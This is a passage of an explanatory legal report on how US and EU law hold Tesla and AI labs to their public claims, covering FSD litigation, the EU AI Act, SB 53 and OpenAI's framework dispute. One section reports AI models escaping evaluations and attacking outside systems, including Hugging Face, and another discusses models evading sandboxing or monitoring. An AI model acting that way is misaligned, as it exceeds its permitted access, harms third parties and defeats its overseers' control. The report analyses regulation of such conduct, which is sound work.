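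Lin did not let the class rely on a second claim, Musk's statement that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the United States. Musk had first promised a demonstration by the end of 2017. He made the claim once at a press conference and three times on Twitter, where one post drew about 300 responses. Lin held that occasional posts by a famous executive, even one with more than 200 million followers, do not show that nearly every buyer saw them. That reasoning is a problem for any consumer case based on Altman's remarks about "Ph.D. level experts".

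Tesla's disclaimers that FSD depended on software validation and regulatory approval did not defeat the hardware claim at this stage. Lin reasoned that a buyer could believe both that the car had the right hardware and that regulators had yet to approve its use. The disclaimers might even have helped to mislead people, by suggesting that regulators were causing a delay that was really technical. The buyers had evidence that Tesla had never applied in California for approval of a car at Level 3 or above.

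From May 2017, Tesla's purchase agreement required customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator unless they opted out. The classes Lin certified covered only Californians who had paid for FSD before then or had opted out, a few thousand people in all. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms had a similar clause, with 30 days to opt out.

On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the class certification. The three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the case continues. But Lin had noted that buyers would have little reason to sue alone, because each loss is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. Unless the buyers can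 define a narrower class, most will probably recover nothing through this case. Other FSD customers filed a related *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in June, which also relies on the hardware claim and says the package cost as much as $15,000. They will face the same objection to class certification.

The ruling makes suits over model cards harder to win. Tesla had kept one sentence on the product's main page in its own shop for almost eight years. If that is not enough to show that buyers saw it, putting a sentence on page 90 of a system card is very unlikely to be enough. The product's name is the only statement that every buyer of FSD must have seen, and the DMV based its case on names. But before Lin's order, the court had already limited the buyers to the hardware and cross-country claims.

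### Laws against the words themselves

Some governments now have rules written for driver-assistance marketing, and others have used general consumer law to the same end.

| Place | Rule or action | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| California | Vehicle Code section 24011.5, in force since 2023 | Makers and dealers may not name or describe a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous |
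| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Ministers can reserve listed terms for vehicles the state has authorized as self-driving; a separate offence covers marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether a car can safely drive itself |
| China | Industry ministry's instructions to carmakers, April 2025 | Carmakers may not advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" |
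| Germany | Munich regional court, July 2020, in a suit by a fair-competition association | Tesla may not use "Autopilot" and similar phrases to suggest that its cars can drive without human intervention |
| France | Consumer protection agency's order, June 2025 | Tesla had four months to stop misleading claims about fully autonomous driving, or pay €50,000 a day |

California's legislature passed section 24011.5 while the DMV's case was under way. The law also requires that customers receive a notice describing the feature's functions and limits when they get the car or a software update. The DMV told dealers about this duty in *Consumer Notices for Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2023). Whether a name is misleading is still open to argument, because the ban depends on what a reasonable person would believe. Its main advantage over general advertising law is that it directs courts to compare the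 name with the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle.

The British Act goes further. Once ministers have listed a term, a prosecutor doesn't need a survey of what drivers understood by it, and only has to show that the company used it to promote a vehicle that lacked authorization. Companies can easily avoid the list by using a new term, which is presumably why the Act also has the second offence. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to protect, and it planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

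China's instructions followed a crash in March 2025 that killed three students in a Xiaomi car whose driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact. As well as restricting carmakers' wording, the ministry told them not to test unfinished driving software on their customers and to get approval before sending out certain updates. Of the measures in the table, only China's limited both what companies say and what they release.

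Tesla changed the name of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in Europe in October 2026 without a court order or a fine. It wanted approval for FSD there, and Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the name "somewhat misleading", according to TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. The product is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe and the UK. The US website still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Dutch regulators had approved a more restrictive version of the system in April but stated that a car with it "is not self-driving". Nobody has confirmed that the software changed along with the name in October (Schock, *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving*, 2026).

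A minister whose support Tesla wanted got the company to adopt a new name across the whole continent within weeks. The German association had needed a lawsuit to restrict Tesla's wording in 2020, and the DMV had needed more than three years from its first accusations.

### What a case against a chatbot would lack

The DMV could prove that "Full Self-Driving" was false by pointing to the SAE definition of Level 3. No comparable scale exists for "safe", "reliable" or "aligned". A lab that calls its chatbot safe can say it meant safer than the last version, or safe for ordinary use, and a court has no outside definition that would let it reject that answer. The best substitute is a term the lab has defined itself, such as the "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A court could hold OpenAI to that definition, but the company can change it, which Tesla could not do with the SAE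 levels.

The name "Full Self-Driving" also describes a capability to every buyer, whereas names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" do not. Claims about chatbots appear in advertisements, help pages and system cards, so a group of subscribers would face the objection that defeated LoSavio's class. A regulator would not face that objection, which is a good reason to expect public agencies to do more than subscribers to enforce these claims.

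Physical harm made the Benavides case possible, and plaintiffs also allege physical harm from chatbots, including the deaths described in the suits over GPT-4o. Chat logs can be as detailed as a car's crash data. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot is a product, although a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

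The division of fault may be a bigger obstacle. The victims in Key Largo were bystanders, so McGee's 67 percent of the fault only reduced Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. In many chatbot cases, the person who relied on the product is also the person it hurt. Under a 2023 Florida law, plaintiffs who are more than half to blame for their own injuries recover nothing in both negligence and product liability suits. If McGee himself had been hurt in a crash after that law took effect, the same division of fault would have left him with no damages.

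For the most advanced models, the harm that labs warn about most is a catastrophe that has not happened. Nobody can bring a case like Benavides over a risk alone, and after a catastrophe the damages could exceed what the company could pay. The DMV's case is a more useful precedent for these models because the judge did not need proof that anyone had been harmed.

That precedent depends on the DMV's power over Tesla's licence, which let it threaten to stop the company's sales in its largest US market for a month. Tesla evidently valued those sales more than the word "Autopilot". The DMV had used a similar power more severely in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The agency said, among other grounds, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology. Cruise had to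 take its driverless cars off California's roads and never restarted the service.

No US agency issues a general licence to sell a chatbot or train a frontier model, so none can suspend such a licence over a misleading claim. When the FTC or a state sues, the lab can usually keep selling its product while it contests the case. Even when a licence is at stake, a regulator that objects only to the wording of a claim should expect only a change in wording. Tesla's investors did not win even that in their suit, which involved the same technology and executive. The Ninth Circuit upheld its dismissal in December 2025 (Perera, 2025, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*).

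## What does EU law do with a provider's own statements?

A company's own statements help determine which duties apply under the EU's AI Act. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name. The EU does not license chatbots, but its regulators can order a company to withdraw an AI product that breaks the Act. Users can also bring claims themselves under EU consumer and product liability law.

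### How advertising can make a product high-risk

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems. Many systems are high-risk because their intended purpose is on a list in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications, judging creditworthiness and detecting cheating in exams. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements".

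A company can therefore make its product high-risk by advertising it for a new use. Suppose a company markets an AI-text detector like Workado's to bloggers, which is not a high-risk use. If it then advertises the same software to universities for catching students who use AI in exams, the software has a purpose listed in Annex III. The company now has to manage the detector's risks, test it for use in exams, design it so that staff can oversee it, and keep records for regulators.

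The seller might rely on an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human decision. An advertisement promising to "catch cheats automatically" would weaken that argument.

Makers of general chatbots can say they had no particular high-risk use in mind. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thought this a good argument unless the provider's own documents refer directly to high-risk uses, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Lawyers who analysed the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification concluded that marketing language counts as well as technical function, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported. Terms of service that ban high-risk uses should help a provider whose advertising is consistent with them. If the advertising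 promotes a banned use, the definition contains no rule that the terms take priority.

### An accuracy figure from test to sale

The provider of a high-risk system must be able to trace an accuracy figure to a suitable test. Before testing, it must choose metrics and thresholds that fit the system's intended purpose. Workado's 98 percent accuracy figure was based on research abstracts, so it would be weak evidence about exam essays.

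Under Article 11, the provider must record the tests in its technical documentation. It must include signed and dated test reports, explain why the metrics are appropriate, and give the accuracy for particular groups of people, such as students writing in a second language. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market.

The figure must also appear in the instructions for use. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could change it. Article 15(3) also requires the provider to declare the metrics it used. The seller of the detector could not print only "98 percent" if it knew accuracy fell to 74.5 percent on other kinds of writing.

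A correct figure can still mislead if the metric is a poor one. Suppose a detector catches 53.2 percent of AI-written texts, as Workado's model did, and wrongly flags about 4 percent of human ones. If 50 of 1,000 exam essays are AI-written, it would catch about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 40 honest students' essays. Its overall accuracy would be about 94 percent, slightly lower than the 95 percent for a detector that never flagged anything.

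Article 15 also requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", so a seller could not make a bad exam detector lawful by describing it honestly, an option the FTC's order left Workado. But the Act does not set a minimum accuracy figure. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act. Until good ones exist, the provider has much freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

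Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including exams, the provider does this itself and signs a declaration accepting responsibility, so nobody independent checks the accuracy figure before the product goes on sale. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

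The provider must keep monitoring the system after the sale. If the provider has reason to think that the system does not conform, it must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall the system, and a national authority can order it to do so. For the exam detector, correcting the number in the instructions would be enough only if the true accuracy was still appropriate for exams.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system put on the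 market before the relevant date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives sellers a reason to launch early.

### What labs must tell regulators about their models

Advertising matters much less for general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other systems. A developer's duties depend mainly on what its model can do, so it cannot reduce them by describing the model modestly. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, though developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

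Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, so these companies have a legal basis for demanding much of what a good model card contains. In addition, the developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains.

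Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

These duties are very general, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a developer can meet them. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter produce two documents that resemble what labs already publish.

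The first is a safety framework, in which a signatory must define levels of risk for each systemic risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation. It must also explain which safeguards it will apply at each level and how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It commits to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if that risk is acceptable. It must give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of adopting it, and review at least once a year whether it has followed the framework.

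The second is a model report, which the signatory normally sends to the AI Office before it puts a new model on the market. The report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. It resembles a system card, but its reader is a regulator who can ask for the evidence. The signatory must publish a summary of the framework and the report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see much less than the AI Office does.

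### What signing the Code commits a lab to

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code's main legal value is as evidence. It is not a contract, and breaking it does not automatically breach the Act. The European Commission describes it as a way for developers to demonstrate compliance, including through external evaluations. A developer that does not sign, such as Meta, has the same duties as a signatory such as OpenAI but must show compliance by other means. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

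Labs can still rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic has often done with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the Code, however, a signatory must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office. Rewriting the framework also doesn't change the lab's duty to reduce systemic risk, which comes from Article 55. If the new version no longer dealt with a serious risk, the Commission could object to it. In the US, the nearest counterpart is California's SB 53.

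That protection depends on the Commission knowing what an adequate framework looks like. The Code leaves each lab to propose its own risk levels, and experts disagree about how to measure many of the risks, so the Commission would find it hard to challenge a lab whose framework is well written but lenient.

### What the Commission can do if a lab's statements are wrong

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, pointed out that requests labs could previously decline became mandatory.

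These powers matter most for claims about a lab's internal practices. To check OpenAI's claim of "universal monitoring", for example, the AI Office could in principle ask for the monitoring records. The office may have too few people to do this often, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The maximum fine in each row below is the higher of the two amounts, except that under Article 99 the lower amount applies to smaller companies.

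| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| The provider of a high-risk system breaks its duties, for instance by giving incorrect instructions (Article 99) | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| A company gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or notified body that has asked for it (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1 percent |
| The developer of a general-purpose model breaks its duties, refuses access, or gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (Article 101) | €15 million or 3 percent |

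artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the amended text of Article 99, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* summarizes both articles. A lab that misleads the Commission about a model risks three times the percentage that the seller of a hiring tool risks for misleading a national authority. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent would be €600 million. Under Article 101, the Commission must find that the lab acted intentionally or negligently.

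The fines for misleading information apply to what companies tell regulators. They don't cover a false statement in a blog post unless the company repeats it in an answer to the authorities. Labs may therefore write more carefully for the AI Office than for the public, and a difference between the two versions could be useful evidence in a consumer case.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

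The first test of these powers concerns AI models that escaped during evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported a similar incident with Gemini in September.

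OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

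The EU AI Office may not have the power to act when a model escapes from a test, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

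Scannell has the stronger argument. Under Article 3, a company puts a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by breaking into it. The virus comparison does not show that the Act covers break-ins, though it is a good argument for a rule that would.

The Commission has other arguments. It considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the main training run and that the developer's duties last throughout the lifecycle. The Act also requires developers to assess risks before they market a model, so a lab that ignored those risks during testing could be in breach once it marketed the model. The Commission's examples of putting a model on the market also include some purely internal uses, according to the law firm Freshfields.

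That last argument could matter for the Hugging Face case. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. Andrš says that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model OpenAI used only internally had the largest confirmed role in the case. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines four readings of the Act that would cover such models and the exceptions that might defeat those readings. The argument is strongest when a lab relies on an unreleased model for its real work, such as writing the code for its products. A cybersecurity evaluation is much closer to the testing that the Act exempts.

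The exemption also affects incident reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. If the exemption is as broad as Scannell thinks, a signatory's promise to control risks during development would be enforceable only for models it goes on to sell.

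### Public statements in consumer contracts

Two EU directives of 2019, one on digital content and services (2019/770) and one on goods (2019/771), require products to have the qualities that a consumer can reasonably expect. When deciding what those qualities are, a court must consider public statements by the seller, the producer and others in the supply chain, particularly in advertising. Consumers therefore do not have to show that an advertisement became part of their contract.

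A seller is not bound by a public statement if it proves that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that the statement had been corrected before the sale in a way comparable to how it was made, or that the statement could not have influenced the buyer's decision. In a case like the California buyers' suit over Full Self-Driving, Tesla would therefore have to prove that its hardware claim could not have influenced the buyers.

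These directives also avoid the American argument over whether hosted software counts as goods, because the digital one covers both digital content and digital services. It applies even to free services if the consumer provides personal data that the company uses for more than running the service. Someone who bought an iPhone from a shop after seeing Apple's advertisements for the new Siri could rely on those advertisements in a claim against the shop, even though Apple made them.

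Disclaimers give sellers little protection under these rules. If a product falls short of what consumers can reasonably expect, the seller is protected only if it told the buyer specifically about the shortfall and the buyer expressly and separately accepted it. A sentence in the terms of service stating that output may be wrong would not be enough. But the buyer must first prove that the expectation was reasonable, and few people could reasonably expect a chatbot never to err. The rules help buyers more when the seller has made a definite claim, such as stating an error rate or advertising a feature that does not exist.

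The usual remedies are a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract. These are not worth a lawsuit to a subscriber paying €20 a month, so a consumer regulator has more reason to act. The directives do not protect businesses.

### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Regulators in EU countries can act under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29), which bans misleading statements and omissions likely to change a consumer's decision. They can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company does not, much as the FTC does under its substantiation rule. Some European actions against Tesla's names for its driver-assistance software relied on this kind of law.

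Under the directive, a company also misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to affect their decisions. This rule could apply to a lab that used its signature of the Code of Practice as a selling point, but probably not to one that signed and never mentioned it to customers.

Italy has gone furthest in applying this law to chatbots. In June 2025 the Italian Competition Authority, which also protects consumers, opened a case against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. It suspected them of failing to warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, according to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*. Because the case concerned an omission, the authority did not need to find a false statement about accuracy.

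The authority had to connect the missing warning to a consumer's decision. According to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, the authority reasoned that people need to know about the risk of hallucinations to choose between competing chatbots. Choosing a chatbot counts as a commercial decision even if the chatbot is free. The reasoning is a little weak, because every chatbot hallucinates and a general warning does not help anyone choose between them, although comparable error rates would.

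DeepSeek offered binding commitments, and the authority accepted them in December 2025 without finding that the company had broken the law. DeepSeek agreed to put warnings in Italian on its website and in the chat window. According to GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it also agreed to translate its terms, which had been available only in English. It had 90 days to carry out the measures and 120 to report on them. According to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, the authority could reopen the case and impose a fine of up to about $11.6 million if DeepSeek did not comply.

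DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, which is unusual for a case about information. It committed to filtering its training data, training the model further on specialized questions and answers, and letting it look up current information from authoritative sources. The authority called this "an experiment in self-correction for AI models", according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*.

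None of the FTC settlements over accuracy claims went that far. But DeepSeek promised to invest without committing to a particular error rate. Most chatbot developers already use all three methods, so DeepSeek could keep its promise by doing what it would probably have done anyway.

Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on 'hallucination' risks* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the authority closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI after they too agreed to inform users better. NOVA AI runs on other companies' models. According to BDK Advokati, the authority noted that those companies warned their own users about inaccuracies, while NOVA AI gave no warning. A company that builds on a lab's model should therefore not expect the lab's disclaimer to cover it.

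### Injuries and the product's presentation

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, and it treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The argument in US courts over whether a chatbot app is a product will therefore matter much less in Europe.

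A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the company presented the product, including its labelling and instructions, and how people could foreseeably use it. Since the test is what the public at large can expect, the victim need not have seen an advertisement. Warnings count too, but a manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product legally safe just by listing everything that might go wrong. It also cannot use its terms to exclude liability.

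The directive also requires a court to presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke mandatory safety rules, including those in the AI Act, that were meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that overstated the accuracy of a safety-critical system could be fined, and people injured by the system could more easily prove that it was defective. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption, and in most countries it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product.

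Chatbot cases may depend on whether the harm came from software or from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed dangerous health advice, telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A lab could argue that a chatbot's bad medical answer is also just information. A chatbot should probably be treated differently from a newspaper because producing answers is what the software does, but the Court of Justice has not decided this.

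Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for harm such as injury, medically recognized psychological damage, and loss of private property or data. Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the July breach. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness caused harm through AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The escapes of 2026 have revived calls for a replacement, including from Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, who discussed the gaps with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

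## Which US laws bind labs to their published safety frameworks?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide what to put in it. This is less demanding than EU law, under which a lab must reduce systemic risk whatever its framework contains. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it. New York has a similar law that is due to take effect in January 2027.

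### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The law requires a safety framework only from a "large frontier developer", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

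A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight during in-house use.

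The framework only has to address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition seems to exclude an attack in which a hacker closely directs the model, however much damage it does, as well as the suicides in the GPT-4o lawsuits.

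SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A lab that promises little in its framework therefore has few commitments to keep.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that contains this information counts as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed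 and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not require anyone's approval for a change or forbid one that weakens the framework. A lab could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change.

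### False statements and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban should also apply to a blog post or an executive's interview, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires.

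The ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a lab said that it monitored every training run, and its managers sincerely believed this but nobody had checked, the statement would be honest but perhaps not reasonable. The FTC's deception rule is stricter, because an honest mistake is no defence to it.

The exception applies only to statements. A lab that breaks its framework because of an honest misreading has still failed to comply, although its honesty might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is.

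The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not specify whether one missing safeguard on one model counts as one violation or as a new one each day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer of that size up to €15 million.

SB 53's penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. SB 53 also gives the Attorney General no specific power to stop a release or a training run, but it preserves remedies under other laws. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit in November accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public.

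Much of the evidence for a case under SB 53 would have to come from insiders. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the response to their reports.

### What the bill lost

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 was much narrower from the start, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the further cuts that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns.

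| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| False statements | Banned | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Risk assessments for internal use of models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
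| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Changing which developers the law covers | The Attorney General could issue regulations | A state department can only make recommendations to the legislature |

Losing the audits probably matters more than the smaller penalty. Even $10 million would be a minor cost for OpenAI or Google, but an auditor could have checked whether a lab was following its framework. Without audits, the Attorney General has to rely on whistleblowers, investigations and what the labs publish.

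### Did OpenAI break its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released it without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

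OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025. One column describes the risks of High cyber capability. The next lists the safeguards, which include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI relies on the phrase "in conjunction with", which is in the risk column. There it introduces the danger that an autonomous model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of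 every other risk.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and it would be odd to require a safeguard against a risk the model cannot pose. But the Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI put the condition in one column and left it out of the other. The framework also deals with autonomy separately, listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when an autonomous model has High capability in any area. If the cyber rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, reached a similar view before the dispute, calling cyber "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment".

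Even on that reading, the allegation is incomplete, because the misalignment rule applies when OpenAI uses a model on a large scale internally, and the public complaint was about the release. Although a company that makes a coding model probably uses it a lot, the Attorney General would have to establish how widely OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.3-Codex and with what protections.

OpenAI could also make a better defence than the one it gave, by accepting that the rule applied and arguing that it had complied. An appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, including showing that the model cannot act autonomously.

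That defence depends on OpenAI's tests for autonomy. The appendix refers to evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". OpenAI had proxy tests and the judgment of its internal safety group, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

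The framework's definitions make the defence harder. A model can reach High by automating a cyber operation from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that met the first definition would nearly meet the second. OpenAI could answer that it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for another reason, such as finding software flaws, or as a precaution, and it later described the model as one it had "treated as" High.

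If the wording is ambiguous, it isn't clear who should benefit. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the company that wrote it, but they tend to interpret an unclear penalty law in favour of the accused. A safety framework under SB 53 resembles both, because the company writes it and can be penalised for breaking it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. If the safety report's explanation changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had 30 days to publish a modified framework with a justification.

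The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of labs.

### What does a "Critical" rating require?

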